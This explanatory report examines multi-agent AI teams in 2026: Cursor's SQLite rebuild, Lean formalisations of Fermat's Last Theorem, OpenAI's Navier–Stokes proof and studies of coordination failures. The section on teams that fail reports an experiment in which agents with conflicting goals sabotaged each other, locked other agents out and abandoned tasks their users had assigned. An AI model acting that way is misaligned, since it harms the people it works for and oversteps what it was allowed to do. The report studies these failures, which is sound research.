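The agents also keep a "Field Guide", a folder of notes with a length limit. Every new agent receives the guide's index when it starts, so it can learn from surprises earlier agents ran into. This part of the design is the most likely to make capability compound. Lin calls the results promising but doesn't report a run without the guide for comparison.

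### Rebuilding SQLite

For the SQLite test, Cursor gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual and told them to implement all of it in Rust. They had no internet access and no copy of SQLite, its source code or its tests. Cursor then graded the result on a test suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents never learned the suite existed, and Cursor's staff checked the code afterwards for cheating.

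The old and new systems attempted the task with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new system's databases passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and the old system's passed between 11% and 77%. With more time, all of the new system's databases passed every test.

The difference was greatest with the model Grok 4.5 in every role. The new system reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to stop the old one before it had run for two. These are the figures for the two Grok runs:

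| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor stopped the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old system also made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times as many as the new one. The new system therefore averaged about one commit every seven seconds, far below its peak of 1,000 a second. A high commit rate can be a sign of wasted effort, and most of the old system's commits probably came from agents interfering with each other's work.

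The lower commit rate also accounts for much of the fall in conflicts. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its early pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits, so it may have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. The remedies may have helped more by preventing pointless changes than by making each change less likely to conflict with another.

The new system also wrote much less code. With Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old system passed 97% of the tests with 19,013 lines of code, and the new one passed all of them with 4,645.

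These results are good evidence that how a team is organised matters, because the models were the same. They don't show which change helped, since Cursor introduced all of them together. Lin also reports only one run for each combination of models and system. The tests check whether queries return the right answers, so a perfect score doesn't mean the database is as fast as SQLite or as good at recovering from a crash. SQLite's source code is public, and the models may well have learned from it in training. That would have helped both systems, so it weakens the claim that the agents worked from the manual alone more than it weakens the comparison between the systems.

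The experiment shows that a well-organised team does better than a badly organised one. It can't show that either beats one agent with the same budget, because Cursor didn't grade an agent working alone on the task. Vals AI did compare teams with a single agent on web applications, though not at equal cost.

### Expensive planners and cheap workers

The cost of a run depended heavily on the models. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists these totals for the new system:

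| Models | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 as planner, Composer 2.5 as worker | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 alone | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 as planner, Composer 2.5 as worker | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 alone | $20,057 |

"Alone" seems to mean that one model filled every role, since Lin describes the code from the Opus run as the swarm's output. Cursor informally graded the runs that used only Opus or only Fable, so their quality is uncertain. The other four runs all ended at 100%.

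Lin's explanation is that only a few moments in a large job need the best model, such as when first dividing up the work and making the main design decisions. After that, cheaper models can follow the instructions. In the Opus and Composer run, the workers handled the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411, while the planner cost $928. In the GPT-5.5 run, the workers cost $9,373.

The Decoder attributes this gap almost entirely to the price of tokens, but its figures suggest that the number of tokens also contributed. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, while the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so GPT-5.5's workers used at least 10.1 billion, nearly four times the other run's total. Each configuration was run only once, so it is unclear how much of that difference would recur.

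Using a planner with a higher price per token didn't reduce the total cost either. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus, but it used so few tokens for planning that it cost slightly less in that role. However, its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers did, and must have cost more than $1,300. Perhaps shorter plans left the workers with more to figure out.

Every graded combination of planner and worker reached the maximum score, so the scores can't show whether their abilities multiply. Composer 2.5 was cheap, but according to The Decoder it performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, so these runs did not test weak subordinates like those in Kim and colleagues' mixed teams. Running Composer in both roles would show whether the expensive planner was necessary, and Lin hopes to test every combination in future.

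Cursor ran and graded this test itself, and it sells tools of this kind. *Introducing Projects* (Lindh) describes a product Cursor launched in September, in which one coordinator can direct thousands of subordinates. Cursor also has an interest in which models look cheap. SpaceX had signed a deal in June to buy the company (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model". The three cheapest combinations in the table all use either Grok or Composer.

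Cursor also left out a competitor's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after its runs went out of control. Lin thought it unfair to rewrite the instructions for only one model. That was reasonable, but the runs suggest that the system's instructions don't work equally well with every model.

### Cognition's case for a single writer

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, has long been sceptical of teams of agents that write code in parallel. In an example from Yan's 2025 article, a controller splits up the job of copying Flappy Bird, a simple mobile game. One subordinate builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both the full original request may not prevent this, because neither can see what the other is doing. Every action involves unstated decisions, such as those about visual style, and agents working separately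 can make conflicting ones.

The three SQL packages in Cursor's old run are the same problem on a larger scale. Cursor's remedy also fits Yan's diagnosis, since one planner settles a question before any workers start. But this works only for decisions the planner can foresee, and workers will still make many small choices that no plan mentions.

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents in its own products. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, argues that they work best when only one agent writes and the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions". One example is a reviewer that starts without the writer's context. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. Yan thinks the fresh start helps because the reviewer has less to read and has to work out for itself what the code does. The article doesn't compare this with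 letting Devin spend the same number of tokens on checking its own work.

Cognition also lets the writer consult another model when it gets stuck. This worked well between two leading models with different strengths. It worked badly when the writer was much weaker than its adviser, because the writer failed to identify when it needed help or what to ask. In Cursor's design, the stronger model decides what to delegate, so this problem doesn't arise in the same way.

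Yan is still doubtful about large swarms of parallel writers. The best-known demonstrations, including Cursor's browser, had a simple success criterion that a program could check, and Yan argues that most real software lacks one. The SQLite experiment came three months later and doesn't answer this objection, because the manual specifies the database's behaviour in detail and every test query has a known answer. A product whose users can't say exactly what they want would be a much harder test for Cursor's planners.

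Cursor and Cognition are closer in practice than this disagreement suggests. Cognition's Devin can now split up a large job, start other Devins to do the pieces and combine their results. Cognition found that the managing Devins gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and wrongly assumed that their subordinates could see what they saw. Yan considers it an open problem how a subordinate that discovers something important can get the others to change their work. Cursor tries to solve this with shared design documents and explanatory comments, but hasn't tested how much they help on their own.

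## Mathematical proofs by a thousand and by ten thousand agents

Formal mathematics has a success criterion that a program can check, which Yan finds missing from most real software. Some of the largest agent teams of 2026 worked on mathematical proofs. Anthropic had a thousand agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI used about ten thousand to solve a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years.

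### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a statement and its proof as code, and the software checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. For example, a person would accept as obvious that the sum of two even numbers, $2m$ and $2n$, is even. To prove it in Lean, the author must supply a number whose double is the sum, which is $m+n$, and a proof that $2m+2n = 2(m+n)$. If an agent offers $mn$ instead, Lean rejects the proof at once and the agent can try again.

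A large team needs Lean's checking because the chance of an error grows with the number of theorems. Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's theorem contains 29,511 theorems. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean also protects against correlated errors, because it rejects an invalid step even if a thousand copies of a model make the same mistake.

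But Lean checks only that a proof establishes its statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. If a faulty definition made no number count as prime, theorems about primes would be easy to prove and worthless. The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let a false proof of the theorem pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A separately written checker is unlikely to have the same bug, and Anthropic ran its proof through two external checkers as well as Lean.

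### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check it, which requires writing out every step that human readers fill in for themselves. Mathematicians expected formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to do it since 2024, and the plan for the initial phase runs to 86 pages.

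Anthropic reported in September 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had finished the job in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The researcher Tianyi Peng directed them with occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

The first attempts failed. The agents made early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated each other's work. DAPLab is a laboratory at Columbia University, where Peng's group had built Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. The effort succeeded after the agents moved to the platform.

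The platform's main idea, according to DAPLab (2026), is a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Suppose an agent wants to prove statement A and sees that it would follow from two simpler statements, B and C. It adds B and C to this shared graph and proves that they imply A. Other agents can search the graph for statements that still need a proof, and pick up B or C. Once both are proved, A is proved too, without anyone having to go back to it. The graph records the whole plan, so no agent has to remember it.

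This arrangement also lets agents prove a long chain of dependent theorems in parallel. If theorem A depends on theorem B, an agent needs only the exact statement of B to prove A, so another agent can work on the proof of B at the same time. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which makes Lean faster and prevents agents from editing the same file. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can search for results to reuse.

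The danger of working this way is that B may be false. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but it wouldn't flag B as false either, so agents could waste days trying to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked a statement before work on it began, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's claim about certain functions was wrong. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned route. These informal checks can miss errors, but a missed error only wastes time and can't make the finished proof wrong.

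The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish a major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, but they finished it that evening.

During the run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean code except the one-line goal. But the agents had a published argument to follow, and they adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation. The literature supplied the top level of the decomposition, much as MAKER's designers supplied its strategy for the Towers of Hanoi, though these agents did far more of the splitting than MAKER's did, turning the published argument into tens of thousands of separate theorems.

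The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, passed 10,000 on the sixth and ended with nearly 30,000 on the eleventh. Their pace rose from about 1,000 a day at the start to perhaps 4,000 a day towards the end. Some of this increase may be compounding, because each finished theorem can be used to prove later ones. But the evidence is weak, because theorems vary greatly in difficulty and the agents could have raised the count simply by splitting the later work into smaller pieces.

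A shared graph can also help small teams. Anthropic's researchers used Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions to have agents formalise another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a repeat of the Fermat proof with one lead and 999 helpers. These are the main differences between the runs:

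| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A lead and a shared database |
| Direction by a researcher | Occasional | None |

The November team started with a list of 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Each had a one-line description. The agents also received the definitions that the statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) that the first team had proved.

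The prompt told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. It gave no other advice on how to organise. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, about one every 90 minutes, each encouraging it to keep going.

The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Such a database handles simultaneous requests through transactions, which are sets of changes that take effect completely or not at all. If two agents try to claim the same task at once, the database can accept one claim and reject the other, without the file locks that slowed Cursor's early agents.

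Each helper worked on its own copy of the code and submitted finished proofs to a shared version, where a grader checked them. Lean checked the proofs, and helpers could find each other's results in the database without going through the lead. This made the lead's job much easier than that of the controller in Anthropic's research system, which had to read and judge its subordinates' reports.

Hardware was one obstacle to larger teams. When Anthropic tried teams of 100 agents on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the thousand-agent run, each agent had its own small virtual machine with no internet access.

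### What the ninefold speed-up measures

Eleven days is 264 hours, so the November run was about 9.2 times as fast. The number of agents grew by a larger factor, twentyfold if "dozens" means 50.

The token counts make it possible to divide the speed-up into two parts. The first team wrote about 23 million tokens an hour and the second about 70 million, roughly three times as many. The second team also needed only a third as many tokens in total:

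$$9.2 \approx \underbrace{3}_{\text{fewer tokens needed}} \times \underbrace{3.1}_{\text{more tokens per hour}}$$

A team with perhaps twenty times as many agents therefore wrote only three times as fast. If the first run had 50 agents throughout, each averaged about 450,000 tokens an hour, compared with 70,000 in the second run. The helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for something to do, or reading, which the count of output tokens leaves out.

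Several differences besides team size could explain why the second team used fewer tokens. Its model was newer, the milestones and definitions gave it a plan that the first team had to work out, and the 47 lemmas let it skip some of the work. The runs therefore don't isolate the effect of team size. Fifty agents with the same model and starting material might have taken ten days or only two.

The 47 lemmas do bear on compounding, because one team produced them and the next could build on them. Repeating the November run without them would show how much they helped. Even a large benefit might not carry over to other problems, because the second team was proving the same theorem, so the lemmas were about as relevant as earlier work can be.

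Another project measures the gain from parallel work more directly. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by researchers at Tsinghua University. Running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast as running them one at a time. One of its proofs is a network of 30,298 statements whose longest chain of dependencies is 458 levels deep. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depends on, the maximum speed-up would be $30{,}298/458$, or about 66. To avoid conflicts, FormaTheoria works one at a time on changes that could affect the whole project. By Amdahl's law, even a small amount of serial work can account for much of the gap between 4.2 and 66.

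### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found a new proof, whereas the Fermat teams had formalised one that people already understood. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force and with finite energy throughout.

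On September 1, OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems. Agents could send messages only within their group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

One of the easier problems was whether a singularity can form without an external force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that the agents could solve Navier–Stokes too. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used the company's programming agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to others, including the group that eventually succeeded. During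 the effort, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

The agents produced a proof after about 88 hours, and formalising it in Lean took another 17. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million.

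The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents sent them over the whole 88 hours, each sent about three an hour, compared with about 39 an hour for each of the 50 agents in Y Combinator's Minecraft colony. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged a message. So a team this large can work only if most members don't need to talk to each other.

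This success came partly from human direction, since people chose where to move the agents and had Codex share ideas between groups. The agents working on Navier–Stokes also received the Euler solution. Compounding would begin this way, with one result helping to produce the next, but OpenAI describes no comparison with agents that lacked the Euler solution, and the improved model may also have contributed.

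OpenAI began the work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. It later traced the rumours to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an external force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. OpenAI might have learned from the rumours that such problems were worth trying, but not how to solve them.

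### How much of the credit belongs to teamwork

In an interview published on September 17, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit for the proof (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*; Chinese translation in 林, 2026, *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*). Brown mainly credited a very capable general model that could work for a long time and think in parallel. In Brown's view, teams of agents get more attention than they have earned because they are new and eye-catching.

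In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*, 许 reports Brown's estimate that the time a person would need for the mathematical tasks models can do grows about tenfold every year. Models went from problems that take a person seconds to ones that take about 100 minutes, at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of that progress came from single models. Brown had expected a Millennium problem to be solved in about 2028.

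Still, nobody measured the 10%, and it is unclear what a share of the credit would mean. Adding agents won't help if the model can't do the necessary mathematics, just as no amount of voting would have helped Llama-3.2-3B with the Towers of Hanoi. A capable model without a team might still have produced the proof, only later. By that comparison, the model deserves most of the credit. But if the achievement is a proof within 88 hours, the team may have been as necessary as the model. Brown also listed parallel thinking among the reasons for success, so the 10% may refer only to how the agents worked together, not to the use of thousands of copies.

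A single agent would have finished later, by an amount that depends on how speed grows with team size. Brown described multi-agent systems as a way to use more computation without making the user wait, at some loss of efficiency because no agent has the whole context. On some tests with GPT-5.6, four agents were twice as fast as one and cost twice as much. Sixteen agents showed a similar pattern but were slightly less efficient. Brown called the speed-up a little less than proportional, though a proportional speed-up would have made four agents four times as fast as one, rather than twice as fast.

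If every fourfold increase in agents doubles the speed, $N$ agents are $\sqrt{N}$ times as fast as one, and 10,000 are 100 times as fast. One agent would then have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year, and used a hundredth of the tokens. If each fourfold increase tripled the speed instead, one agent would have needed about 15 years. Small differences in the speed of teams of four therefore lead to very different conclusions about teams of ten thousand. Brown said that OpenAI doesn't know how long one agent would take, and that a proper series of tests at this scale would cost too much. The company could more easily test 64, 128 and 256 agents to see how the speedup changes as teams grow.

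These estimates also assume that one agent would eventually succeed, but it might keep pursuing an approach that doesn't work. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, call this an "idea basin" and provide the best evidence that organisation matters more than Brown's figure suggests. They gave 23 very hard problems from the ArXivMath benchmark to GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that worked in phases solved 78%. The phased system explores alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer.

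These scores correspond to 8, 13 and 18 of the 23 problems. The difference between independent agents and a team of four is only five problems and could be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the difference between 8 and 18. Exploring and checking also use tokens, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. But the model was the same in every arrangement, so a model can be capable of solving a problem and still fail because of how its users organise the work.

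This doesn't contradict Brown directly. Lattimer and colleagues chose problems that the model could sometimes solve, which is where organisation is likely to matter most. A much weaker model would probably have failed in all three arrangements, and a much stronger one would have needed no team. Navier–Stokes may have been near the limit of what OpenAI's model could do, so organisation could have mattered a great deal there. But the Euler result, from a group about a hundredth of the size, suggests that this model could solve important open problems without an enormous team.

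Patel was more impressed by the scale. Patel estimated that a person would need 4,000 years of full-time work to think through 130 billion tokens, and was surprised that splitting so much thought among 10,000 agents had not wasted more of it. The run can't show how much was wasted, because all the figures come from one team size. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is closer to Brown's view and doubts that large swarms will make AI dramatically more capable.

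Brown and Anthropic also differ on how much structure to give a team. Anthropic appointed a lead for its thousand agents. Brown's group prefers to give agents little more than the ability to send each other messages, which appear directly in the recipient's context. In 林's translation, Brown objects that in the usual design, a subordinate with an unclear task must either stop to ask the controller or guess, and can't consult a colleague working on something similar. His group's agents still formed a hierarchy, with some acting as something like middle managers. They did not develop it entirely on their own, because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate and given them some guidance on sensible communication.

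### The classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math formalised the far longer proof of the classification of finite simple groups, with a team about the size of Anthropic's first one. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

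That is more than a hundred times as many pages as Wiles's proof, in about twice the time. The page counts exaggerate the difference, because Wiles relied on a large body of earlier work that the Fermat team had to formalise too. Still, a proof of this length didn't need a thousand agents. People did more of the planning here, since Axiom gave the agents a blueprint at the start. The blueprint had 108 milestones, which the system split into about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

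The blueprint followed the published proofs, some of which were wrong. 虎嗅网 counts 34 major deviations in which the published logic did not hold up. The most serious was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which relied on a claim that fails for one particular group. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a proof that takes a different route around the problem. The repair required a new theorem, which came out of work with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. So a team can recover from a mistake in the plan it receives if the checker reveals where the plan fails and someone can find another way.

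### Why mathematics suits large teams

Long before they had AI agents, mathematicians knew that some problems suit large groups. In the Polymath projects, volunteers worked together online on open problems. According to Quanta Magazine, Terence Tao, an early participant, looked for problems that would break into simpler ones people could work on largely in parallel. Tao also expected that organising and checking the contributions would be the hardest part.

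A proof can be split into lemmas that agents work on separately. Once a lemma has an exact statement, one agent can prove it without knowing what it is for, and another can use it without knowing how the proof works. This makes a lemma easier to hand over than a software component, which can return the right results and still be too slow or clash with the design of another component. Proofs from different agents don't have to match in style. The first Fermat proof was seven times as long as the second, and Lean accepted both.

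Lean also does much of the checking that worried Tao, more reliably than Cursor's reviewers. With a sound proof checker, a team can accept work from its weakest member as safely as from its best, so a low success rate wastes computation without making the accepted work less reliable. This makes it practical to use a thousand helpers even when many of them fail.

Mathematics needs no physical experiments, so additional agents can keep thinking without waiting for one to finish. Chemists can't shorten a reaction by adding people to the team, and Brown expects AI research to have the same problem because training runs take time.

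The Navier–Stokes run suggests that a large team may not need formal checking at every step. OpenAI describes the Lean proof as a separate stage that began after the agents had found their argument, so during the 88 hours of searching they probably relied largely on each other to catch mistakes. A search without formal checks can waste a great deal of effort on a false lemma before anyone notices. A middle course is to formalise parts of the proof during the search. Anthropic reports that Claude often does this when working on new results, and appears to use the fragments to test whether an idea is on the right track.

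## Experiments in which teams fail to coordinate or learn to cheat

Mathematics suits large teams because a lemma has exact boundaries and Lean rejects invalid proofs. Most other work lacks at least one of these advantages. Several experiments from 2026 examined how teams go wrong without them.

### Searching for software flaws

As in mathematics, agents searching software for security flaws can work in parallel by examining different code. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code.

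With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). But the independent agents were told to look only in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the team's flaws were elsewhere. The team found flaws at a fairly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64, perhaps 32 of them in the core directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the code that both searched.

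Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to choose where to look, which Anthropic could also give to independent agents. Those agents might then all search the same places, whereas a forum lets agents see what others have covered. The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

The team's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which could have made the team more capable over time. The team found flaws at a constant rate, which shows no sign of this, but the easiest flaws probably ran out first, which could have hidden some improvement. The choice of model clearly mattered, since a team running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

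### Building a game together

In the search for flaws, an agent that missed one did not harm the others' work. Anthropic also tested a job whose parts depend on each other. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. One version of the prompt told the agents to form groups and cooperate. Another specified the groups, such as programmers and play testers. The third appointed one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

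The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for human players, and their interfaces were baffling. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games.

The models differed much more in how they combined their work. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The problem grew with team size. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on files other agents had written.

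Cursor's planners did much better than the chief executive agents in Anthropic's experiment, but Cursor's system also had a detailed manual and special procedures for conflicting changes. Telling agents whom to obey doesn't settle how their work should fit together. Anthropic compared teams only with other teams and didn't report how well a single agent would have done.

### Agents that make the same choice

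In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, and several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each member of a team could build anything impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have compared notes.

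Copies of a model make correlated choices for the same reason they make correlated errors. They differ only in what they have read and in the software around them, so they tend to do the same thing in the same situation. This is harmless when they choose story titles but harmful when they share a limited resource. In one run, agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

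*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 16 agents used two simulated servers. Each agent had one job to finish. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A, the ten it turned away switched to B, and the eight that B turned away went back to A. All 12 groups behaved this way. The groups finished sooner when the agents could not see the request counts.

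In another test, A had failed and then recovered. The software showed the nine agents with unfinished jobs a record of a successful request to A. The number of jobs they could complete in the next round was

$$C = \min(m, 6) + \min(b, 2)$$

where $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B. The maximum is eight. Agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose A in each of 24 trials, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. If each agent had chosen A at random with a chance of 7/9, they would have completed about 7.4 on average. Every agent had correct information and made a defensible choice, but the group wasted a quarter of the available capacity.

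When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent in a group a different number, with no instructions for using it, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out across the servers and completed more jobs. This difference between the agents helped, whereas more information about the servers would not have filled the two unused places.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of such agents on forecasting questions. By the formula for correlated voters, ten of these agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

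Giving copies of a model different roles does not reliably make their errors independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies of a model acted as an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic. The correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors stayed between 0.67 and 0.93 on all six sets of questions. The sceptic's errors were much more independent on some sets, but on one they had a correlation of 0.98 with the advocate's. Mixing different models helps somewhat. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), four different Claude models all misread a teammate 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus, even though the mixed models were individually less accurate.

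### Facts that only one member knows

Teams should have an advantage when their members know different things, but they often fail to use it. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces to work by Stasser and Titus. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben, and every fact about the candidates is equally important. Everyone knows the same two points in Ann's favour, and each person knows a different one of the four points in Ben's favour. Each person therefore counts two points for Ann and one for Ben, although the full count is four to two for Ben.

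Human groups often choose Ann. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, with 400 trials per model. The agents discussed two options and then voted. A majority chose the right option in about 85% of trials with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with other models. Four agents voting at random would reach a correct majority 31% of the time, so for most models the discussion helped little or not at all. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

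The single agent's score rules out the explanation that the questions were too hard. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison to separate failures of interaction from failures of reasoning. The comparison favors the single agent, though, because it starts with more information than any team member has. A team is most useful when no single agent could read everything, and in those cases no fully informed agent is available to replace it.

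A controller can avoid this failure if its subordinates report facts. If they report only conclusions, the controller receives four recommendations to choose Ann, which look like strong agreement. Asking each subordinate for the evidence against its recommendation would bring out the four points for Ben.

### One agent for everyone or one each

The members of those groups had the same goal. Anthropic also gave three agents conflicting ones, by having each convert the same program into a different language without telling it about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but the most capable models often locked the other agents out first. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed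 to a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

Milder conflicts arise when people who share something each have their own agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each agent served one person. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, set in four environments:

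- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers share machines that test code, and cannot all merge their changes before a deadline.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in.
- Friends or colleagues share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them has a particular request.

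The table gives results for two models in the first three environments. For the budget and the code, the score is a percentage of the best achievable value. For the clinic, it is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the patient they displaced unbooked.

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
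|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

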